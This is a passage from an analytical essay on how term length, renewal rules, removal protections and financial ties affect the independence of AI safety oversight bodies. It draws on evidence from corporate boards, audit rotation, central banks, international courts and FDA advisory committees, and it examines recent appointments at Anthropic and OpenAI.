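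Schuett and colleagues propose a rule against removing members for their decisions, and renewal therefore needs a similar rule. One option is to renew every willing member automatically, up to a fixed limit, unless the appointing body publishes a serious reason not to. Another is to let someone else decide, such as a parliamentary committee, though experts might then try to please the committee. Under Meta's approach, fellow members recommend who is renewed, which reduces the company's influence but makes dissenters depend on their colleagues, as Anthropic's trustees do.

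The UN has not said whether members can stay after February 2029, or whether the choice would again begin with the Secretary-General. Members who want to stay might avoid offending anyone who could influence the decision, including their own governments. Or they might assume that their seats will end and speak freely. A clear rule against reappointment would remove the temptation to play safe.

A single, longer, non-renewable term is the most direct answer to the objection. If members do vote with reappointment in mind, it removes that incentive. But it also forces the body to lose its best members, which is a serious drawback in a field with few qualified candidates. Experts who can't stay also have to think about their next job, which may well be at a developer, so a single term on the EU panel would need a cooling-off period.

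## Does long service weaken independence?

Long-serving members may grow loyal to managers they have worked with for years, or they may learn enough about the organisation to know when its managers are wrong. Whether a term limit is worth the loss of a body's best members depends on which happens more often. Most seats on AI companies' safety bodies are too new to show this, so the evidence has to come from directors and auditors of ordinary companies.

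The case for long service is that outsiders start out knowing little. *On Long-Tenured Independent Directors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) quotes William George, a Harvard Business School professor who served as an independent director on nine boards and had industry-specific knowledge "in exactly none of them". Someone in that position may need years before they can judge what managers tell them.

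### Directors who stay for twenty years

Vafeas (2003), in *Length of Board Tenure and Outside Director Independence*, tested these two views on outside directors, who sit on a company's board without working for it. His sample came from Forbes firms in 1994, according to the literature review in *Outside Director Tenure Length* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2023). Directors with twenty or more years of service were almost twice as likely as other outside directors to have a profession that tied them to management. When these long-serving directors sat on the committee that set the chief executive's pay, that pay was higher, especially if the chief executive was powerful. Vafeas concluded that directors need term limits.

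This goes further than his evidence. Serving on a board for twenty years doesn't change a director's profession, so these companies may have picked friendly directors from the start, and a term limit would then let them pick more. Later research also contradicts the result on pay. Kim and colleagues describe a study of American firms from 1998 to 2013 by Dou, Sahgal and Zhang, who found that firms with more long-serving directors paid their chief executives less and that those directors attended more meetings.

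### A peak at about ten years

Huang and Hilary (2018), in *Zombie board*, looked for a point at which the benefits of experience run out. They followed 2,222 large and medium-sized American firms from 1998 to 2010 and compared the average length of service of each firm's outside directors with the firm's value a year later. They measured value by Tobin's Q, which is roughly a firm's market value divided by the value of its assets.

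Firm value, measured by Tobin's Q, was highest when outside directors had served about ten years on average. An increase in average tenure from five to seven years was associated with a rise in Q from 1.697 to 1.720, a little over 1%. A decrease from 13 to 11 years was associated with a gain about half as large. The quality of financial reporting and of decisions on acquisitions and executive pay also rose and then fell as average tenure increased.

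These effects are small, and unobserved differences between firms could explain them. Huang and Hilary therefore examined sudden deaths of outside directors, because nobody chooses when those happen. Over three days, the firm's shares lost 1.4%, adjusted for the market, if the death moved the board's average length of service away from the best level, and gained 1% if it moved the average closer. This is good evidence that investors care about length of service, but it doesn't show that the directors who died had been too close to management.

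The ten-year peak refers to the average service of all the members of a board. If every member serves exactly nine years and the seats come up at regular intervals, that average is only about four and a half years at any time. Taken literally, the curve therefore counts against a strict nine-year limit at a typical company.

Huang and Hilary also found that the best length of service depends on the firm. Long service generally did more harm where the chief executive was powerful, for example as founder or chair of the board. Short service did more harm where outside analysts struggled to understand the firm. An AI developer run by its founder is likely to have both problems, so the average result doesn't show whether longer or shorter service would suit it better.

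### Companies choose whom to keep

If long-serving directors seem friendlier to management than new ones, this could be partly because directors who quarrelled with the chief executive have already left. In that case, comparing the two groups will exaggerate how much long service changes a director's attitude to management.

Conversely, a failing company may have trouble recruiting, so its old directors stay and long service appears to cause the failure. The chief executive's tenure matters too. *CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2017), a study of American boards from 1918 to 2011, found that board independence rises in the year a new chief executive arrives and declines with each further year they stay. If directors and a chief executive have served together for fifteen years, it is hard to tell whose long service weakened the board's independence.

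A law that forces directors out avoids part of this problem. In 2020 South Korea barred outside directors of listed companies from re-election after six years at one firm or nine in the same business group. About a third of the 1,838 firms that Kim and colleagues examined had at least one director over the limit.

When the government announced the plan, shares in these firms did better on average than shares in similar firms without long-serving directors, but the effect depended on how well the firms were governed. Kim and colleagues estimated that having a long-serving director added 3.45% to the share-price reaction at the worst-governed firms but took 3.70% off it at the best-governed ones. Investors apparently thought that well-governed firms would lose useful directors. The announcement was part of a larger package of reforms, but the results were similar when the final text came out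 four months later.

South Korean companies must also disclose how each outside director votes. In the two years before the limit took effect, long-serving directors voted against 0.05% of proposals, about a third of their colleagues' rate. Their replacements later voted against proposals about four times as often as the long-serving directors had.

These ratios rest on very few dissenting votes. The long-serving directors cast 23,859 votes in those two years and dissented 12 times. All outside directors together dissented 89 times in 79,610 votes over four years, and 44 of those dissents came in 2021. A single dispute in which four directors vote no together could noticeably change the comparison. The limit also took away other directors' hope of re-election, which may explain part of the later rise in dissent.

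### Auditors who have to rotate

Accounting offers another test. The partner who leads a company's audit checks the work of its managers, as an AI safety committee does. Many countries require that partner to hand over the audit after a set number of years. Because the rule sets the date of the handover, the company can't use it to drop a strict partner or put it off to keep a lenient one.

Lennox, Wu and Zhang, in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, used Chinese data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors make to a client's draft accounts. They found better audits in the years just before and after a mandatory rotation. Supporters of rotation give two reasons to expect this. A new partner brings a fresh perspective, and a partner who knows that a successor will soon read the files has a reason to be careful.

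Other studies found no such benefit, or found harm. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) compared the first two years under a new partner with the last two under the old one and found lower-quality financial reporting under the new partner, especially at larger clients. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2020) studied American public companies from 2008 to 2014. On average, it found no sign that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner improved them.

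One measure that did change was the number of restatements (corrections to published accounts), which rose in the first two years after companies rotated audit partners, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2020). New partners may be catching their predecessors' mistakes, or the change of partner may be causing new ones. The American rule also forces partners out after five years, so the data don't cover a ninth year of service.

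When an audit partner rotates off, the firm still has its files and staff who know the client, but a member who leaves a small safety committee may take most of its knowledge with them. Gipper and colleagues found that audit firms prepare for rotation by having the next partner shadow the current one. A safety committee could do the same by letting a new member attend meetings for several months before the old one leaves.

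Old loyalties can also survive a break. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* studies audit partners who return to a former client after a cooling-off period. They tended to treat the client more favourably than partners without that history. Clients that had just faced large audit adjustments were also more likely to get their old partner back. A term limit that allows members to return after a gap may therefore do little to protect independence. South Korea's limit doesn't let directors return to the same company.

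### Why share prices are a poor guide to safety

Most research on directors is about whether long service is good for shareholders, but a safety committee sometimes has to act against their interests. Suppose it delays a model at a cost of $2 billion to the developer, and the delay removes a 1% chance of an accident that would cost outsiders $500 billion. On average the public gains $5 billion, but the developer's shares would probably fall, so the committee would look like a failure by Huang and Hilary's main measure.

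Audit adjustments and votes against management are more relevant to safety because they record overseers disagreeing with the people they check. They can still mislead, though. A respected director with ten years' experience might persuade managers to drop a reckless plan before anyone votes on it, and would then appear in the South Korean data as never dissenting.

### Nine years on AI bodies

The UK's nine-year threshold for ordinary companies doesn't bind any of the main AI oversight bodies, but it can serve as a benchmark for them. None of these bodies has existed long enough for a member to have reached it.

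| Body | First members in place | Nine years reached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | 2023 | 2032 |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | May 2024 | May 2033 |
| UN scientific panel | February 2026 | February 2035 |
| EU scientific panel | June 2026 | June 2035 |

A nine-year limit that counts only service on these bodies would have no effect until 2032. An EU expert would reach the limit midway through a fifth two-year term.

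Members may, however, have ties to the organisation that predate their committee service. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, was one of the first members of OpenAI's SSC, according to Fortune (2024). Inside Philanthropy lists him as a current member of the committee and describes him as the longest-serving director on OpenAI's board. His committee service comes to about two and a half years by December 2026, but he was already on the board when it dismissed Altman in 2023. If a nine-year limit counted years on the board, he would reach it before any of his colleagues. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists him as an independent director.

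D'Angelo's record fits both views of long service. He voted to dismiss the chief executive, which is about as far from deference to management as a director can go, but of the four directors who did so, only he kept his seat. He may have kept it because he was more acceptable to Altman's side than the other three, or because he was better at negotiating. We can't tell which from a single case. The case also shows why the people who remain on a board are a poor sample of those who once served on it.

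A committee can also mix long-serving and new members. The OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026 that its new director, Paul Christiano, would also join D'Angelo on the SSC. Kim and colleagues' review offers some support for this approach. It cites Li and Wahid's finding that American companies were less likely to restate their accounts if their audit committee members had served for different lengths of time. Huang and Hilary thought such differences mattered less than the average length of service.

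### Are years the right unit?

Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that OpenAI had predicted it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own estimate was several months to several years. If the early end of that range is right, a member could start a three-year term overseeing human researchers who use AI and finish it overseeing AI systems that do the research. The problem of outdated expertise would then arise within a single term.

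Loyalty may also develop faster on a safety committee than on an ordinary board. Huang and Hilary note that company boards meet four or five times a year, so a director attends about 36 to 45 meetings in nine years. A safety committee that met every two weeks would hold that many in less than two years. If familiarity comes from working together rather than from time passing, a nine-year limit is far too long for such a committee.

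Some knowledge stays useful from one model to the next. A member who remembers that managers promised last spring to fix a security flaw can ask about it this spring, whichever model is under review. Such memory is most valuable where outsiders struggle to see what is going on, which fits Huang and Hilary's finding on firms that are hard to understand.

Years are probably a better unit for term limits than model generations or reviews. The developer controls the release schedule and the names of its models, so if terms were counted in generations, it could end a difficult member's term early by calling a few minor updates new generations. Terms shorter than nine years and regular outside briefings would probably help keep members' knowledge up to date.

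### Data that would settle the question

Christiano wants the rest of the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". For safety bodies, this would require a record of each major decision: what management proposed, what each member asked for, how each member voted and what finally happened. It would also need members' start dates and why any of them left. Companies could publish the record after a delay, with security details removed.

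Votes alone would take too long to show whether long service weakens independence. South Korea's outside directors dissented about once in 900 votes. At that rate, a five-member committee voting on 20 models a year would produce about one dissent in nine years. Researchers would have to combine data from several bodies and also count milder forms of resistance, such as requests for more tests or for conditions on a release. They could then check whether long-serving members make fewer of these requests, and whether later incidents show that the requests were justified.

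The record would still include only the members whom somebody had chosen to keep. A new body could avoid this by drawing lots for the length of its first terms, so that some members serve two years, some four and some six, and by dismissing members early only for misconduct. Those still serving in year five would then owe their long service to the draw, not to good relations with the developer. If they had become noticeably easier on the developer than in their first two years, and newcomers reviewing the same models were not as lenient, long service would be the likely cause.

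## Does the threat of removal or non-renewal weaken independence?

South Korean directors may have dissented more after the 2020 limit partly because they could no longer hope to stay beyond six years. If so, length of service may matter less than whose approval a director needs to keep the seat.

Supporters of secure tenure want to remove the need for that approval. They favour a single long term, with dismissal only for misconduct.

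Suppose a panel member earns $100,000 a year in a three-year term that a ministry can renew once. Near the end of her first term, a vote that annoys the ministry would cut her chance of renewal from 80% to 40%. She may still vote honestly, but doing so would lower her expected earnings by $120,000. If she had a single six-year term instead, the same vote would cost her nothing.

### Central bank governors

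The largest body of evidence comes from central banks. Governments often want them to lend freely, especially before elections, and too much lending causes inflation. Researchers can therefore use inflation as a rough measure of how often a country's central bank yields to this pressure.

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, compared up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. They scored each central bank's legal independence, giving higher marks for longer terms and stricter limits on dismissal, and separately counted how often the governor changed. Governors could leave long before their legal terms ended. Argentine law gave the governor four years, but governors lasted about 13 months on average because by custom they offered to resign whenever the government or even just the finance minister changed.

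In developing countries, faster turnover of central bank governors was associated with higher inflation. Cukierman and colleagues estimated that a country with 10% inflation whose governors stayed for five years would have had about 19% inflation if they had stayed for a little over two. The link was clearest where governors changed at least once every four years, about the length of an electoral cycle. A governor who expects to leave before the government does has little reason to start a policy whose benefits come later.

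In the same study, however, the legal term had little effect on how long governors actually stayed. Together with differences between decades, it explained only about 7% of the variation in turnover. In industrial countries, stronger central bank laws went with lower inflation, but this came from limits on lending to the government. The rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal made no significant contribution. By analogy, a charter that forbids the release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities might protect the public more than one that protects the tenure of the committee members who would vote on the release.

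It is also unclear whether turnover causes inflation or results from it, because a central bank governor may lose the job for failing to control inflation. Cukierman and colleagues found that high turnover in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next, and that high inflation predicted higher turnover. They concluded that each contributes to the other. They also warned that an obedient governor may stay for a long time. Iceland changed its governor less often than any other country in the sample, yet had the highest inflation of the industrial countries.

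Later work weakened the result on turnover. Sturm and de Haan (*Inflation in Developing Countries*, 2001) built a new data set that covered more countries and extended into the 1990s. Once they controlled for other influences on inflation, turnover often had no significant effect. Where it did, the result depended on including high-inflation countries. Klomp and de Haan (*Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, 2010) combined 59 studies that measured independence in various ways. They found significant publication bias, but also a genuine effect of independence on inflation.

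There is fairly good evidence that independent central banks keep inflation lower, but weaker evidence that job security for their governors does. The evidence that job security helps AI safety committees may be weaker still. Inflation figures are published every month, but a committee that gives in to pressure may leave no visible sign until something goes wrong.

### Judges who can't serve again

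The European Court of Human Rights has one judge for each of its 46 member countries. Each government nominates three candidates, and a parliamentary assembly elects one. Until 2010 judges served six years and could be re-elected, so a judge who wanted to stay needed a new nomination from a government that might be a defendant before the court. Because judges sign their dissents, the government could see how its judge had voted. In June 2010 a single nine-year term replaced the renewable one.

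The legal scholars Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argued in 2017 that no international court can fully achieve more than two of three values: judges' independence, their accountability through reappointment, and transparency about how each judge voted. If governments decide on reappointment and can see each judge's votes, they can punish a judge for a particular decision. The European Court of Human Rights gave up reappointment. The EU's Court of Justice kept six-year renewable terms but publishes no dissents, so a government can't easily tell how a judge voted.

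Secret votes protect members less in small groups. Members of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body served four-year terms, renewable once, and didn't sign their dissents. But only three members heard each case, and their names were public. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea because it objected to decisions in cases he had heard. A five-member AI safety committee would have much the same problem, and a unanimous decision would reveal how every member voted.

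Dunoff and Pollack relied partly on interviews with 19 current and former judges at four courts. The interviews are useful for understanding how judges see the pressure, but they can't be used to determine how many votes it changed. Dunoff and Pollack also did not claim that renewable terms always compromise a court. In a reply described in *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack*, Helen Keller and Severin Maier object that independence depends on more than whether a term is renewable. They define independence as freedom from improper outside influence, not all outside influence.

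Publishing members' votes creates a problem if the members of an AI safety body need reappointment, because the appointing authority can use the record to decide whom to drop. The body could publish its reasons immediately and withhold each member's votes until that member leaves. Outsiders would then have to judge a reappointment without knowing how the member had voted, which is roughly the trade-off that Dunoff and Pollack describe.

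### How two government AI panels ended

The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that works on the responsible use of data and AI, had an advisory board of outside experts. In March 2023 the board still had only an interim chair, according to its minutes (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023). Six months later all the members' terms ended and the government appointed no successors. The board closed on 9 September 2023, according to its withdrawn membership page (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2021).

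The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the government had disbanded the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation without a public announcement, shortly before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In a written answer that October, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023), a minister said that the board members' terms were fixed and that the centre would now draw on a broader pool of expertise from across its department.

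The fixed terms may have protected each member until the last day, but because all the terms ended together, the government could close the board by letting them expire, without dismissing anyone. If one or two seats had come up each year, the government would have had to leave them empty one after another or openly abolish the board. There is no evidence that ministers were punishing the members for their advice.

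The American case was more abrupt. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. Its members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the acting head of DHS ended all memberships of its advisory committees with immediate effect, according to Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025). Pandagle's *DHS Director Puts a Stop on All Advisory Committee Membership* lists the AI board among those affected. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) shows that the department abolished the board itself that March.

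The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave two different reasons for dismissing the members of its advisory panels. In its January memo, the department said it was eliminating the misuse of resources. A spokesperson quoted in The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* said the department would no longer tolerate committees that push agendas undermining its mission or "the President's agenda". Advisers who heard the second reason could reasonably conclude that they might lose their seats for giving unwelcome advice.

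The dismissals also interrupted an investigation by another of the department's panels, the Cyber Safety Review Board, into a Chinese hack of American telecommunications companies. In a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), a senator accepted that every president has a right to their own advisers but called it shortsighted to dismiss the old ones before replacements were ready.

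Neither case shows whether members had softened their advice beforehand in the hope of staying. The DHS board was also an odd example of independent oversight, since several members ran companies that sold AI. Both cases show that secure terms give individual members little protection if the government can close the whole body.

### Trump v. Slaughter

American law used to protect some regulators much more strongly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms. Congress allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired two of them, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service didn't fit his administration's priorities.

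The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) upheld the president's removal power by six votes to three and overruled a 1935 precedent. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials who exercise the president's executive power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. He added that officials free of the president often become more subservient to Congress. This is a serious objection to secure tenure in general, because protecting overseers from one authority can give another more influence over them.

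The president can now remove an FTC commissioner at any time, so a fixed term sets only the latest date on which the commissioner must face reappointment. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) predicts that the same will be true at dozens of agencies with similar rules. It would very probably also be true of a federal AI safety commission that could write binding rules and take developers to court.

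The ruling leaves open whether Congress can give removal protection to members of bodies that exercise no executive power, which might include a purely advisory AI panel. If it can, Congress could give secure seats only to federal overseers who can't force a developer to do anything. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, citing its distinct history. The ruling concerns the president's power over federal officials, so it doesn't affect company boards or the EU's panel.

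The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. Suppose a five-member AI commission needs four votes for any decision, and no party may hold more than three seats. The president could still fire two opponents, but the commission then couldn't act until the Senate confirmed a replacement. This would block every release if developers need the commission's approval to release a model, but would let every model through if they can release one unless the commission votes to stop it.

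### How long it takes to replace a majority

Where nobody can dismiss members early, how fast a new appointing authority can take control depends on when their terms end. If a body has five members with five-year terms, one of which ends each year, and none of them supports the new authority, it needs three vacancies for a majority. The first comes within a year and the third two years after that, so the authority must wait between two and three years. If all five members had one-year terms that ended together, it would wait at most one year.

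Early resignations can shorten the wait, depending on who resigns. Call the members A to E in the order in which their terms end. If E resigns on the authority's first day, the authority fills that seat at once and then needs only A's and B's seats, which takes between one and two years. If D resigns as well, it needs only A's seat and waits at most a year. But if only A resigns, the authority gains nothing, because it still has to wait for C's term to end. A developer that wanted a friendly authority to take control of the board sooner would therefore do best to hire E away from it.

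Once the founders' special voting rights end, Anthropic plans to divide its board into three classes, with one up for election each year. With seven seats, the classes would have two, two and three members, so electing a new majority of four would take two annual elections.

| Body | Nobody resigns | One late-expiring member resigns at once | Two late-expiring members resign at once |
|---|---|---|---|
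| Five seats, one term ending each year | 2 to 3 years | 1 to 2 years | At most 1 year |
| Five one-year terms ending together | At most 1 year | At most 1 year | At most 1 year |
| Seven seats in three classes | 1 to 2 years | At most 1 year if the next class has three seats, otherwise 1 to 2 years | At most 1 year |

("Late-expiring" means D or E on the five-year body and anyone outside the next class on the seven-seat board.)

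A new appointing authority usually has some allies on the board already. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that FTC commissioners serve staggered terms and that no party may hold more than three seats. If the five seven-year terms ended at equal intervals, a president with no allies on the commission would need 2.8 to 4.2 years, or most of a presidential term, to replace a majority. But Trump already had two Republicans on the commission when he took office, so he needed only one more for a majority. The former chair, Democrat Lina Khan, resigned within weeks, as former chairs customarily do, which gave him a seat to fill before he had fired anyone.

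These waiting times hold only if members can finish their terms. Since the ruling in Slaughter's case, a president can remove FTC commissioners in a day, although replacements still need the Senate's approval. During OpenAI's 2023 crisis, directors lost their seats within days without being formally dismissed.

### Members who deserve to go

The obvious objection to secure tenure is that it also protects idle members and those who have taken the developer's side.

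Removal for cause works fairly well against idleness and corruption, because a charter can list grounds that outsiders can check, such as missing half the meetings in a year or hiding a payment from the developer. Removal is poorly suited to a member who attends every meeting, takes no money and sincerely agrees with the developer every time. If members could be removed for always taking the same side, a developer could use that rule against someone who sincerely disagreed with it every time. The only safe remedy is to wait for the term to end, which is a good reason to prefer terms of five or six years to nine. Staggering the terms also helps, because a mistaken appointment then fills only one seat.

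The procedure for removing a member matters as much as the grounds. In August 2025, Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, for cause. The Supreme Court ruled against the administration because it hadn't given her a chance to argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Chief Justice Roberts warned that lifting the order keeping her in office during the lawsuit would turn her protection into "little more than at-will employment" (quoted in Ballotpedia). The Court, which split 5–4, didn't decide whether Trump had good cause.

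An AI safety committee faces the same danger on a shorter timescale. Suppose it votes 3–2 to delay a model for ten weeks. The developer accuses one of the three who voted for the delay of leaking secrets, and the board suspends her while it investigates. The remaining four vote again and split 2–2, so the delay lapses and the model comes out in week three. The investigation clears her in week eight and she gets her seat back, but by then the model has been out for five weeks.

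Accusations against a committee member are sometimes true, so a developer may need to cut off the member's access to its systems at once. The rules could allow this while keeping the committee's earlier decisions in force until someone outside the company has ruled on the charge. They could also let a substitute vote in the meantime, provided the developer doesn't pick the substitute. A guilty member's vote could still delay a safe model for a few weeks, but that risk seems worth accepting.

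### Better tests of the threat

The June 2010 change at the European Court of Human Rights offers a promising test. It extended the terms of judges then in their first term to nine years in total and barred them from serving another, so they no longer had a reason to seek renomination. Researchers could compare how often each judge sided with their own government before and after the change. Judges might also change with experience, so the comparison should include their votes in cases against other countries. If they became tougher only on their own governments, the hope of reappointment had probably made them more lenient.

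The EU's scientific panel on AI will provide a weaker test in mid-2028, when all its members' terms end. If, among equally active experts who want to stay, the Commission drops a larger share of those who pushed for alerts than of those who didn't, that would suggest it punishes unwelcome warnings. The comparison wouldn't show whether other experts had kept quiet to avoid being dropped.

A new panel could test whether the threat of non-renewal weakens independence by assigning members' terms by lot. Half the members would get a single six-year term, and the other half a three-year term that the appointing authority could renew once. If members with renewable terms asked for fewer tests and delays as the renewal decision approached, and for more again after winning a second term, the threat of non-renewal would be the likely cause. If the two groups behaved alike throughout, a panel could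 keep renewable terms, which let the appointing authority drop a poor member after three years.

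## What holders gain from a seat, and the rules on leaving it

An overseer serving a single, non-renewable term can't be reappointed but may still hope for something else from the developer. One criterion in the asset test is whether a holder can profit from the seat, and the salary may be the smallest part of that profit.

Suppose a panel member earns $100,000 a year and has a 10% chance of a later job with the developer that would be worth $2 million more to her than her next-best option. That chance has an expected value of $200,000, or two years' pay. If a vote the developer dislikes would cut the chance to 5%, casting it would cost her $100,000 in expected value, even though nobody can dismiss her or reduce her salary.

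A seat can also bring access and business. A researcher may get to study unreleased models and talk to engineers whose experiments no university could afford. An overseer who runs another firm may hope that the developer will offer that firm better prices or early use of new products. The effect of prestige is less clear. A well-known judge or economist has a reason to be vigilant, since a disaster caused by a model could damage their reputation, but may also want to avoid a public quarrel.

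In 2026, four people who joined the bodies that oversee Anthropic and OpenAI had ties of this sort.

### A trustee who joined the company

On 21 January 2026, Anthropic's Trust appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California. According to Anthropic (2026), he was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy research institute, and planned to return to Stanford University in July.

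About six and a half months after his appointment, Anthropic hired him as its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments. He reports to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, according to a Reuters story in Business Standard, *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. As a trustee, he had helped choose the directors who supervise her and Anthropic's other executives.

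No published rule required Cuéllar to wait before joining Anthropic, and the company mentioned no cooling-off period when it announced the move. It said he had stepped down from the Trust to join the company and that the Trust would choose a successor in the normal way. Cuéllar said that democracies must set the terms on which AI advances and that there was "no more consequential place" to work on this than Anthropic. Amodei praised his judgement and public service record.

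Reuters quoted a friend of Cuéllar's who expected him to work well with the Trump administration, but it quoted no critics of the move. One obvious criticism is that other trustees may now see their seats as a route to a senior job. Still, at least five trustees had left by August 2026, and Cuéllar appears to be the only one who went to Anthropic.

Anthropic's announcement left out when the job talks began and whether Cuéllar stepped back from the Trust's work while they went on. The Trust appointed Ben Bernanke in July. If the talks had already begun, Cuéllar may have helped choose one of the people who elect Anthropic's directors while he was a candidate for a job at the company.

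### A government adviser on OpenAI's safety committee

Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Trust, but left in April 2024 to lead AI safety at a new US government institute. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests advanced models.

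In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and its SSC. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He kept his post as a senior adviser at CAISI, where he will take no part in any model evaluations or anything related to OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

He had to recuse himself from some work, because American law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect the finances of an organisation they help to run. Staying out of every model evaluation probably goes further than the law requires, but it makes sense because a harsh report on a rival's model could help OpenAI. He never left government, so no cooling-off period applied there. No published rule makes a former Anthropic trustee wait before joining a competitor, and more than two years had passed anyway.

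Under the arrangement, the government loses Christiano's help with model evaluations, which he had worked on at CAISI. Even with the recusal, he knows what he learned there about other developers' models, so OpenAI's rivals have to trust him to keep it confidential.

Christiano wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

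The coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) finished its review shortly before Christiano's appointment. It had asked OpenAI to find a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board and who knew about safety as well as philanthropy. He fits that description. A director with no previous ties to OpenAI, Anthropic or the government would have looked more independent, but would probably have known much less about the risks.

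### Two customers on OpenAI's boards

David Vélez, founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, joined the boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and its public benefit corporation in July 2026. Both banks were already doing business with OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2025), 20,000 BNY employees were building AI agents with its products. The trade publication PYMNTS reports a multiyear agreement between the two companies in *BNY Teams With OpenAI to Bring ‘Transformational’ AI to Banking*.

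Nubank also helps to sell OpenAI's products. It has offered its Brazilian customers between one month and a year of free access to ChatGPT Go, a paid version of the chatbot, depending on the type of account. OpenAI advertises Nubank's use of its technology on its website.

The OpenAI Foundation mentioned none of this when it announced the appointments. It described the two men's experience in finance and philanthropy, and quoted its chair, Bret Taylor, saying it would be invaluable as OpenAI served more businesses. Vince said AI required strong governance and responsible deployment, and Vélez said it had to be "grounded in trust".

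The agreement with the California Attorney General doesn't bar customers from the board. The promised independent majority can't include employees, managers or people with compromising relationships, but the PBC's own board decides which relationships are compromising. The agreement sets no limit on how much business a director's firm may do with OpenAI, and requires no waiting period between being a customer and joining the board.

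Vince will also chair the audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable, citing The Wall Street Journal. The agreement allows only independent directors on that committee, so the board has presumably judged him independent. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to publish its standard for independence. The coalition accepts that Sam Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the company is keeping its promise under a narrow definition of independence. But the coalition thinks most of the directors have business ties or investments that could affect their judgement, so they would not be independent under a broader definition.

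A customer can have conflicting interests. A bank that builds its products on OpenAI's models may want the next model quickly, but it would also suffer badly if that model helped criminals break into its accounts. The announcement gave neither man a seat on the SSC, but both sit on the board that can change the committee's membership.

### Few candidates, many connections

None of these facts shows that anyone made a biased decision. The public doesn't know how Cuéllar voted as a trustee, and Christiano, Vélez and Vince had only just taken their seats.

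These moves also have a good innocent explanation. Few people understand advanced AI well enough to oversee it, and most of them learned about it at a developer, in government or at one of a few research groups. They bring that knowledge with them when they move. Christiano can tell the SSC how government testers look for dangerous capabilities. Cuéllar co-led a study that informed SB 53, a California law that protects AI whistleblowers and requires large developers to report on their safety practices, so he may help Anthropic take such rules seriously. Vince was once chief risk officer at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which is useful experience for an audit committee.

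But a developer trying to win over its overseers might make the same appointments. To find out whether such ties change what people do, researchers need to compare many decisions by people with and without them, and so far only older fields have enough decisions to compare.

### Votes on new drugs

The best evidence comes from the outside experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medicines. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared the financial interests reported by 1,379 committee members with the 15,739 votes they cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

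| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the company, relative to members with no ties |
|---|---|
| Only to the company whose drug was under review | 1.49 |
| To that company and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) |
| A seat on an advisory board for that company alone | 4.97 |

These are odds ratios, so 4.97 doesn't mean that a member of a company's advisory board was five times as likely to vote for it. If members without ties sided with the company 60% of the time, a ratio of 1.49 would raise that to about 69%, and a ratio of 4.97 to about 88%.

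Companies may have recruited doctors who already thought well of their products. If so, the payments didn't change anyone's vote, and banning them would achieve little. The distinction matters less to someone choosing a committee, because a member's bias towards the company is a problem whether the payment caused it or followed from it.

The bias may also have made little difference to the final advice. Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, examined meetings from 2001 to 2004. Excluding members with conflicts would usually have made the vote less favourable to the drug, but would never have reversed the majority. One biased vote is much more likely to decide the result on an AI safety committee, which may have only four or five members, whereas Pham-Kanter's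 figures work out at about 13 votes per question.

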